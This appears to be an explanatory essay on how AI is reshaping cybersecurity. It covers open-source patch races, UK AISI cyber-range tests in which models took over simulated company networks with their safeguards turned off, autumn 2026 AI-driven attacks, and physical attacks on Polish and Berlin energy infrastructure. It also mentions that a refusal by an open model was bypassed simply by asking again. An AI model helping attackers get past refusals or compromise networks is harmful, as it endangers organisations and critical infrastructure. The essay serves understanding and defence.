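The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that AI developers should do more, because they are finding flaws faster than anyone can sort through them. By Varian's reasoning, the party with the most to gain should pay, and that is not obviously the AI developers, since companies that build products on free software have at least as much to lose. One-off payments would run out while the code keeps changing, which is why OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) calls for sustained investment.

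### What attackers learn from a fix

While only the finder and the maintainer know about a flaw, it is dangerous only if somebody else finds it. Releasing a fix helps others find it, because anyone can see which lines changed in an open-source project, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of other software. Everyone who hasn't installed the update still has the flaw, so they need to install it before attackers build an exploit.

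Maintainers try to shorten this race with an *embargo*, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until the fix can be released to everyone at once. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents make embargoes less effective because they can turn public clues into working exploits. Some clues are hard to avoid in open-source projects, because developers usually discuss and test changes in public. The same problem weakens the convention of withholding a flaw's details for about 45 days after the patch. If a model can work out the details from the patch, withholding them mostly keeps them from people without such a model.

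Attackers were getting faster even before these models existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Users rarely patch that quickly. If half of the remaining unpatched users install a patch each month, 89% are still exposed after five days. A model that cuts the time to exploit from five days to one therefore adds little danger for these users, most of whom were already patching too late. It matters more for organisations that normally patch within two or three days, which until now were mostly safe.

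Suppliers are speeding up the steps they control. In September 2026, Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). A fix finished at a random point in the cycle waits a week on average, although a supplier can release urgent fixes separately.

Installing fixes is the hardest step to speed up, as a flaw called Log4Shell showed in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a small group of volunteers maintained and a huge number of Java programs used to record their activity. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to record specially written text. The volunteers released a fix within about a day of the flaw becoming public, but attackers were already exploiting it.

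Many organisations did not know they had Log4j, because it was inside products they had bought, sometimes several layers deep. They had to wait for each supplier to release an update. The first fix was also incomplete, so those who had acted promptly had to update again. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. If Anthropic's model had found the flaw a year earlier, the volunteers could have fixed it before attackers knew of it, but the copies inside other products would have been just as hard to reach. The 629 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard are therefore an upper limit on what users have gained so far. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

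### Whether defenders can run out of flaws to find

The optimistic view is that the overload is temporary. Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Until recently, automated tools missed many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, so an attacker could spend months of expert time finding one that defenders had overlooked. Mozilla has found no type of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. It has also seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It infers that future models won't uncover entirely new types of flaw, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they could understand.

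Knowing that the number of bugs is finite doesn't help defenders much, since Anderson's Brian also faced a finite number. Mozilla's argument depends on search becoming so cheap that defenders can find them all. The Firefox results do not yet show this. A better model found twelve times as many bugs as its predecessor had found two Firefox versions earlier, so the earlier search had missed most of them, and nobody could have known that from its results.

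A second search can provide better evidence of how many flaws there are. Suppose two independent searches of the same code each find 100 flaws. If 80 flaws appear in both, the first search found about 80% of the total, which is therefore about 125. If only ten appear in both, the total is about 1,000. This method underestimates the total when some flaws are so obscure that both searches miss them, and two similar models are likely to miss the same ones. In the early test of OSS Scanner, at most 11 of the 97 findings repeated something already known, so those 48 projects still had many unreported flaws.

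The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a harder test than Firefox, with over 41 million lines of code and thousands of contributors. In the autumn of 2026, its maintainers accepted 19,671 changes during the *merge window* for version 7.4, the short period when new work goes in. *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that this was a record. The figure covers all changes, including new features. *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said AI might not be the only cause. Developers expected version 7.4 to receive long-term support, which gave them a reason to get their work in.

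Counts of vulnerabilities are more relevant. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who were "completely overwhelmed", and TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which the number rises steeply. The kernel's maintainers register almost any fix that might affect security, so most of these flaws are probably minor. A rising count also doesn't show whether the supply of flaws is running out, because the count would rise at first whether the search was finding most of them or only a small fraction.

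A falling count would be stronger evidence, and there is an early sign of one. *Le flot de correctifs Linux générés par l'IA atteint son apogée* (2026) reports that on 8 November Torvalds noted that developers in one part of the kernel, eBPF, were merging fixes faster than new AI bug reports arrived. He suggested that the worst of the flood may be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). This is good news about the maintainers' backlog, at least in eBPF. It is weaker evidence about how many flaws remain, because reports also decline when the current models have found everything they can. The next model could start another flood, as Mythos Preview did at Mozilla.

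Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 100 a year to a program, and defenders find and fix half of all the flaws in it each year. The number left at the end of each year settles at 100. If AI raises the share that defenders fix to 90%, it settles at 11. If AI also lets programmers write three times as much code, with as many flaws per line, it settles at 33, which is still fewer than before AI. But if the code triples and defenders can't speed up their repairs, as many volunteer projects can't, it settles at 300.

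Mozilla also acknowledges in a footnote that, as AI does more of the programming, code may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding flaws may grow at least as fast as models' ability to find them. That would undermine Mozilla's reason for expecting no new types of flaw.

AI can also reduce the number of new flaws in released software. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check their code before releasing it. If a check catches a flaw, the programmer who has just written the code can correct it, nobody has to install a patch, and attackers have no published fix to study.

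## AI agents against whole networks: British tests and the attacks of autumn 2026

A single flaw is rarely enough to steal a company's research or stop its factories. After getting in, an intruder has to collect login details, move from machine to machine and reach the system that matters, preferably before anyone intervenes. This has usually taken skilled people days or weeks. The most informative public tests of whether AI agents can do it alone come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It runs them on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising and measuring attacks.

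### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The agent gets standard security-testing tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

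In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 total steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18.

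In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step makes a model much more likely to complete the whole attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completes three runs in ten would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time. Raising that to 98.4% would double its completed runs to six in ten. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed three.

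Ten attempts are too few to tell such models apart with confidence. A model with a constant 45% chance of success would complete three or fewer of its ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The newer Mythos Preview is better evidence of progress, because it was the first model to complete both ranges AISI had at the time, including one that simulates an industrial control system.

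The Last Ones was an easy target. It had no defensive software, nobody monitored it, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also built in the vulnerabilities, so a route to the database was certain to exist. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, vulnerable company networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

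### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody planted a way in. The range tested whether a model could find a route that the designers did not know about.

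The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of accounts and permissions, for corporate, management and research use. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, its machines run protective software, and administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer. The agent starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the network. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI tells it nothing else.

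| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released the model. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

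A model with a 78% success rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so twelve successes do not show that the model always succeeds. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra models also worked differently from anything AISI had seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

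The size of this gap is less surprising given the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The paper reports average success on short, separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 100% and 94% respectively on simulated network attacks. Modest differences like these can compound over a long attack. A model that succeeds at 85% of steps would complete a chain of 32 only about once in 180 attempts. This calculation overstates the effect, because real steps are not independent and an agent can retry the ones it fails. Still, a model can go from never taking over a network to nearly always doing so without a dramatic change in its scores on short tasks.

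The costs are low enough to change which organisations are worth attacking. The 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones, a much easier range, would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. An agent at $168 per attempt would cost less per success even if it succeeded only a tenth as often as the expert.

Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Two models now solve the range, Zero Energy, every time, so AISI can use it to compare later models with them only by time and cost. AISI took five months to build the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it, so the people who measure these abilities are also struggling to keep up.

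### How far the result carries over to real networks

AISI switched off the models' *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to stop customers from using a model for attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not describe the public versions. They describe what someone with unrestricted access could do, such as the maker, a thief who copies the model, or anyone once an equally able model is free to download.

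The agents also had an easier start than AISI intended. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have got through the outer layer. The mistake was not enough on its own, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and failed every time. The mistake is also realistic. If specialists who spent five months on a small network overlooked one, a company with a hundred times as many machines has probably overlooked several.

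A more serious limit is that no person or AI responded to the attacks or investigated what the protective software on the machines reported. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, started at six o'clock on a Friday evening, would finish before half past nine on Saturday morning. A company with staff on duty all night would have 15 hours to notice it, while one whose only technician goes home at five would find out on Monday.

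Irregular's tests suggest that detection would still catch many of these agents. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was much better at breaking in. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This conflicts less with AISI's result than it seems to, because Zero Energy was not fully hardened. Its updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection that did not work well inside the simulation.

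Zero Energy differed from real networks in other ways. It had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, and AISI calls such a network unusual. In one respect it was harder to attack than most companies' networks, because it had no real users who might reuse a password and no forgotten old servers. AISI says that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could all improve on its results. The tests are strong evidence that an agent can take over a carefully built network that nobody is watching, but they don't show how it would do against a good security team.

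### Record patching, then a rise in attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the most advanced AI could transform attack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. But as of 22 September, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

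During the quiet summer, AI agents were already able to break into real systems. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Attacks may have risen only later because criminals needed time to obtain suitable software, learn to use it and work out how to profit from it. Reports also lag behind attacks, so part of the rise may have begun before anyone could see it.

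Between September and late November, organisations in several sectors reported attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", according to NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, as summarised by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These programs let a model plan an attack and carry it out with ordinary security tools. Their developers originally meant them for authorised testing. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that the attackers tried weaknesses across an organisation's internet-facing services in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

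The most specific public case is an October attack that compromised the European Commission. Martin writes that a framework called Artex was reportedly behind it. This is fairly direct evidence of AI use because it names both a tool and a victim, although "reportedly" leaves some doubt. It does not show how much of the work the AI did, or whether a person could have got in the same way.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. On 5 December it also warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). In November, the head of the NCSC had predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the title of NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The FBI's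 warning suggests that this forecast was too optimistic, at least for the world as a whole. But a campaign can target a power company without getting into it, so the warning is better evidence of what attackers are trying to do than of how often they succeed.

Japan's figure is the most striking but the least clearly linked to AI. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes unauthorised access by any means. A break-in at one shared supplier could also produce hundreds of reports from its customers, as in the common-mode failures described earlier.

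The NCSC saw more attacks that used AI, but it has published no count, and the attackers might have carried out some of them by hand otherwise. If 100 attackers were working manually in August and 40 of them switched to an AI framework in September, AI-assisted attacks would rise from zero to 40 with no additional victims. Incident handlers who have learned to recognise Artex will also find it more often. Japan's figure shows many more breaches, but not what caused them. Together, the British and Japanese evidence makes it likely that AI contributed to a real increase, but nobody has yet shown how much.

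### Old weaknesses and the organisations that have them

The autumn attacks showed little of the ingenuity in Zero Energy. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. The frameworks made the attacks faster and cheaper, and they search exhaustively and learn at once from their failures. The agency wrote that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now "be found in minutes".

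An attacker's thoroughness matters most against organisations that are secure almost everywhere. Suppose a company has 500 services facing the internet, and one of them has an old weakness. An attacker with time to check 50 finds it 10% of the time, while an agent that checks all 500 finds it every time. The company's risk used to depend on how many of its services were weak, because attackers could check only a few, but one weak service is enough for an attacker that checks them all. Cheap agents therefore move real organisations closer to the strict weakest-link model, in which the average quality of defences has no effect on security.

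*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicted in 2025 that trailing-edge organisations would suffer most. Many of them had spent little on security because attackers seemed unlikely to bother with them. That reasoning fails once AI makes marginal attacks profitable. Attackers would also build exploits faster, so a lagging organisation that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow.

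The autumn evidence supports the first prediction, with some reservations. Martin reports the NCSC's view that AI is reducing the margin for error among organisations that fail to do the basics, which is close to what the paper expected. But the agency has not published a breakdown of victims by size or quality of defence, and the European Commission is a large institution, not a small firm with one technician. Large institutions can still neglect some of their systems. A bank can keep its payment systems up to date while a branch office runs a booking page that has not been updated since 2015. It may therefore be more accurate to speak of trailing-edge systems than of trailing-edge organisations.

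When attacks were expensive, small suppliers like Kojima were seldom worth attacking, which also protected the larger companies that depended on them, such as Toyota. This protection was free, and neither the suppliers nor their customers can restore it now that it is disappearing.

### Whether attack is easier to automate than defence

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* gives reasons to doubt that their agents will cancel out the attackers'. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, began the September piece with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical while defenders' are all "political".

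The first part of his argument is that attackers' agents often get clearer feedback than defenders' agents. An attacker's agent can tell when it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malicious program makes contact from inside the victim's network. Automated tools do well with signals this clear, because they can detect a failed attempt and try something else. Developers can also train models on these signals. A defender's agent often has no similar signal. If it changes a firewall rule and no intrusion follows, the change may have blocked an attack, or there may have been no attack.

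The second part is that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails usually loses a little computing time. Defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a patch that cuts off remote staff or a rule that blocks customers' orders disrupts the organisation much as an attack would. Chismon remarks that a board may see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, and he concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

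Whether automated responses are worthwhile depends heavily on the number of false alarms. As a rough example, suppose a company's systems raise 1,000 false alarms for each real intrusion, and an agent disconnects the machine every time. If a needless disconnection costs £2,000 in lost work and an intrusion costs £1 million, the agent would do £2 million of damage to prevent £1 million. With 100 false alarms per intrusion, the damage falls to £200,000 and automation is worthwhile. It could also be worthwhile at 1,000 if a milder response were enough, such as asking users to log in again, which at £20 a time would cost £20,000. The NCSC's framework for deciding what to automate reflects this, because it includes how far an action reaches and how easily someone can reverse it.

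Chismon's argument is strongest for responding to an intruder on a live network and applies much less to finding weaknesses beforehand. A defender who attacks its own network gets the same signal as an attacker, and can do much of the work on a copy, where breaking something does little harm. The frameworks used in the autumn attacks are tools for this kind of self-testing. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists hardening systems among the ways AI could help defenders. But after an agent finds a weakness, somebody still has to approve a change to the live system, which brings back Chismon's "political" problem. Project Glasswing had much the same difficulty, with weaknesses found far faster than they were repaired.

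Attackers do not get clear feedback on everything either. An agent can tell that it is inside a network, but not whether somebody has noticed and is watching it. It can practise beforehand against commercial security products, which anyone can buy, but not against the particular analyst who will be on duty. This may be one reason why Irregular found so little progress in evasion. The NCSC likewise describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect. It warns that this may change if developers make stealth a priority, and Chismon's argument does not rule that out.

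For now, attacking agents make enough noise that defenders can detect them with little effort, provided that somebody is monitoring the network. A large company with a night shift can spot an agent trying every way in in quick succession. The trailing-edge organisations that agents are most likely to get into are also the least likely to have a night shift. A defensive agent that could investigate alarms and wake one person when something looked serious would help them. It would also avoid most of Chismon's objection, because it would not change anything by itself. He recommends beginning with low-risk uses of this sort, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts.

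The NCSC says that following best practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, which fits the old weaknesses that the agents exploited. This is reassuring for organisations willing to do the work, but it is a weaker guide to future attacks. The agency sees noisy attacks more easily than quiet ones, so its sample probably contains too many crude attempts. Zero Energy also followed many best practices, yet two models took it over in every completed run. It had no people or systems responding to alarms, and best practice would need to include them before anyone could expect it to stop models that capable.

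Even if defenders can prevent these attacks, they may not do so. Security agencies have given much the same advice for decades, and the trailing-edge organisations are those that have not followed it. Chismon's view is therefore consistent with the NCSC's general advice. He expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and he tells organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" because they cannot yet rely on automated defence. The NCSC is working on automated defence through a project called Cyber Shield, but Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe.

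In its annual review, the same agency expects defenders to keep the structural advantage because they own the environment. Chismon points out that the owner also bears the consequences when something breaks. Ownership helps a defender that has already installed sensors and tested ways of shutting down parts of its network, but it helps much less when an unprepared company has to decide in the middle of the night whether to disconnect its order system.

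### How long before everyone has these models

The companies that make the strongest models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. They lose this control with an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task in AISI's tests, but that asking again was enough to get past the refusal. AISI regards the delay between the best closed models and comparable open ones as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the closed models can act before everybody has the same abilities.

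Estimates of this delay vary. In 2025, AISI's internal tests put it at 6 to 10 months. Later tests found shorter delays, and The Decoder's headline puts the figure at four months. AISI cautioned that these tests covered progress only up to February 2026 and did not predict whether open models would match the jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the delay at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The groups used different tests, but Epoch AI's larger figure is consistent with those jumps having lengthened the delay again.

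If Epoch AI's lag holds, open models would match Mythos Preview's April performance by October or November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra's by May or June 2027. With a four-month lag, they would match Astra by March 2027. These dates assume a constant lag, and a model that matches another on average may still fail at long attacks, where small differences in reliability matter a lot.

The autumn attacks began slightly before the first of these dates and did not require a model as good as Mythos Preview. The NCSC attributes them largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. Weaker open models can evidently find a forgotten key. If the NCSC is right, the rise since September reflects an earlier generation of AI, and open models with the abilities that AISI measured this year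 have not yet added to it. Because of resellers, the lag is also a poor guide to when determined criminals will gain those abilities. They may not have to wait for an open model if they can get past a closed model's safeguards.

How useful six months would be depends on what needs doing. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day as AISI's results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advises organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. A small firm could switch off unused services in an afternoon if it knew which ones they were. Patching within hours is harder because it requires staff who are always available and systems that can restart without warning. Some organisations also depend on equipment whose makers stopped issuing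 patches years ago. Replacing it can take several annual budgets, so for them the lag is too short even if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

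## Power, water and other physical sites

Much of the equipment that takes years to replace is in power stations, waterworks and factories. These sites depend on *industrial controllers*, small computers that run pumps, valves, breakers and other machinery. An intruder in another country who reaches a controller through a network can stop a turbine. Attackers who come in person or send a drone don't need network access.

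### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, likens the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because the hackers asked for no ransom and tried only to destroy. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that Britain and the European Union have blamed Russia's Federal Security Service.

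The attackers exploited basic weaknesses. Each farm's firewall was also its gateway for remote access, and it accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have let the attackers into many of them. Behind the gateways, the attackers found controllers and other devices that still had their factory passwords, and used those passwords to wipe or disable the equipment. Where an operator's computer had a different password, they failed to guess it and the computer survived.

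The power stayed on because the damaged controllers only connected the farms to the grid operators. Turbines and solar panels can generate electricity without that connection, although the operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The attackers might also have been able to stop generation with the access they had. But according to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped, so the strict weakest-link model did not apply to them.

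Intruders, probably the same group, had been exploring the large heat plant's network on and off since March. On the day of the attack, a data-destroying program began running on more than 100 machines. The plant's security software detected the program altering decoy files and stopped it.

The more serious danger from the attacks was probably that people would be left without heating in freezing weather. If the plant had stopped, the grid could have brought in electricity from elsewhere, but heat travels only through local pipes. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The NCSC has also written that 500,000 people could have lost power. CERT Polska's findings don't support these claims, since its figure of nearly half a million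 refers to heat customers.

The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from one of the wind farms, across a private mobile network managed by the local grid operator, to a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that such settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread abroad. The wind farm had followed the grid operator's rules for keeping intruders at a farm out of the operator's systems, but those rules did not cover how the farm managed its mobile router.

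The intruders studied this plant for 11 days, then shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat. Managers assumed that a maintenance contractor had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Before the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, nobody had connected unexplained incidents in this way.

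AI played a small part in the Polish attacks. The investigators think a language model probably wrote one function of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturer, because its style differed from the rest of the code and its comments made no sense. The function was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only parts of each file, but it was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

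### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers at American sites, including power, water, food and chemical plants. According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers look for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, and disguise their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies believe the attackers are mostly studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such scripts.

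The warning is good evidence that somebody is using AI for this purpose, since five agencies signed it and it describes the activity in some detail. It is much weaker evidence about harm. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* notes that the agencies mention no high-impact attacks. The agencies also don't say how many sites were affected or how they know that AI wrote the scripts. The scripts rely on free software that engineers already use to communicate with these controllers, so AI supplied only part of the capability.

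Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial systems for weaknesses, is more pessimistic. He says that the observed activity is the first half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The smaller Polish heat plant fits this description, because the attackers studied it for 11 days and then needed less than five hours to disrupt it. If Proctor is right, AI would help attackers most by shortening the study stage.

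Earlier in August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 American states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers targeting the utilities' controllers. No interruptions to the water supply have been confirmed, perhaps because the attackers did not attempt any, or because waterworks often have storage tanks and staff who can work the valves by hand.

### Why the equipment is slow to update

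A bad update to a controller can stop a plant, just as an attack can. So although the American agencies tell owners to install fixes as soon as possible, they also tell them to test every update away from the live plant and check that it works with other suppliers' equipment. A small waterworks may have no spare controller to test on, and installing the update may mean stopping the machinery. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a fix released at a random time waits six months on average, while attackers may need only days to build an exploit.

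Controllers also stay in use for a long time, and the models under attack include some that Siemens introduced in the 1990s. The contractor who maintains a controller may have connected it to the internet without the owner knowing. The agencies write that owners "may not realize" this, and Proctor makes the stronger claim that most users don't know.

Installing a new version does not help if its protections are left off. Some of the controllers at the Polish farms could check whether an update really came from the manufacturer, but the owners had to switch this feature on, and none had. Even if they had, attackers could have bypassed it through a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later version. However, factory passwords contributed more to the damage in Poland than missing updates did, and owners can usually change a password without stopping any machinery.

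### When a grid loses several elements at once

In April 2013, unknown attackers fired on a substation at Metcalf, California, for nearly 19 minutes. They knocked out 17 transformers, the machines that raise or lower voltage, and caused more than $15 million in damage, according to ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014). Grid operators rerouted power around the site, so there was no local blackout.

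Grids have spare capacity for such losses because engineers plan them by the *n−1 rule*, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any one element, such as a line or a transformer. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines. If this overloads one of them, protective equipment disconnects it and its load shifts to the rest. Suppose three 100-megawatt lines supply a town that needs 200 megawatts. If one fails, the other two have just enough capacity to supply the town. If two fail, the third is overloaded and disconnected, and the town loses power.

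The n−1 rule works well against accidents because independent faults seldom coincide. If each line is out of service one day in 100, two particular lines are out together only one day in 10,000. Planning for more losses is also expensive, since the town would need a fourth line to survive two failures. Planners would also have many more cases to check. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. But an attacker can make failures coincide, and the rule gives no protection against that.

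On 3 January 2026, arsonists in Berlin set fire to a bridge that carried power cables across a canal. Within about 40 minutes, 15 cables failed, and 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses lost power, according to the city government's reply in *Stromausfall im Berliner Südwesten am 3. Januar 2026* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026). The outage affected 74 care homes and was the city's longest since 1945, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (OSW, 2026). The far-left Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility, although a later statement in the group's name disowned the attack.

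The five high-voltage cables on the bridge satisfied the n−1 rule, because if any one failed, the others could take over. The rule does not require cables to follow separate routes. If each cable were out of service one day in 100, independently of the others, all five would be out together about once in 27 million years. But because they shared a bridge, a single fire disabled all five, which is called a common-mode failure. Years earlier, the grid company had changed its plans so that main cables would be laid separately when they were replaced, and it was already working on separate routes at this site. But the cable systems on the bridge dated from between 1972 and 1983, and a city replaces such systems slowly.

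The last customers got their power back after more than four days. The average affected household was without power for about three days, by a rough calculation from the restoration times. Averaged over all of Berlin's roughly 2.4 million electricity customers, the outage lasted about 80 minutes per customer, about nine times the average customer's total outage time in 2024.

The grid had also satisfied the rule before an arson attack on two Berlin pylons in September 2025, according to the German government's answers in the Bundestag's *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (2026). Grid operators are now considering whether to develop the rule further. Separate routes would help against a fire at one place, but they are not enough against attackers who can strike two places. In October 2022, somebody cut two communication cables, at points hundreds of kilometres apart, that the German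 railways used as backups for each other. Trains across northern Germany stopped for about three hours.

### Could a few substations black out a country?

Physical attacks that disabled nine key substations out of 55,000 could reportedly black out the United States for weeks or months, particularly on a hot day when the grid was already under strain. The finding is from an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American grid. The Wall Street Journal reported on the study in March 2014, and NPR's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014) describes that report.

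The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) confirmed that FERC's staff identified critical substations and simulated their failure. But the number nine came from unnamed people familiar with the research, and outsiders cannot check the model's assumptions because the model is secret. There are good reasons for the secrecy. FERC's acting head said that the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility", according to Courthouse News. *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that the inspector general thought the study should have been classified.

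Even if the finding is correct, the attack would be very hard to carry out. There are about 10^37 ways to choose nine substations from 55,000, and nearly all of those combinations would cause only local outages, so the attackers would need to know which substations matter. They would also need to disable all nine. If they had a 70% chance of disabling each one, independently, they would succeed only 4% of the time.

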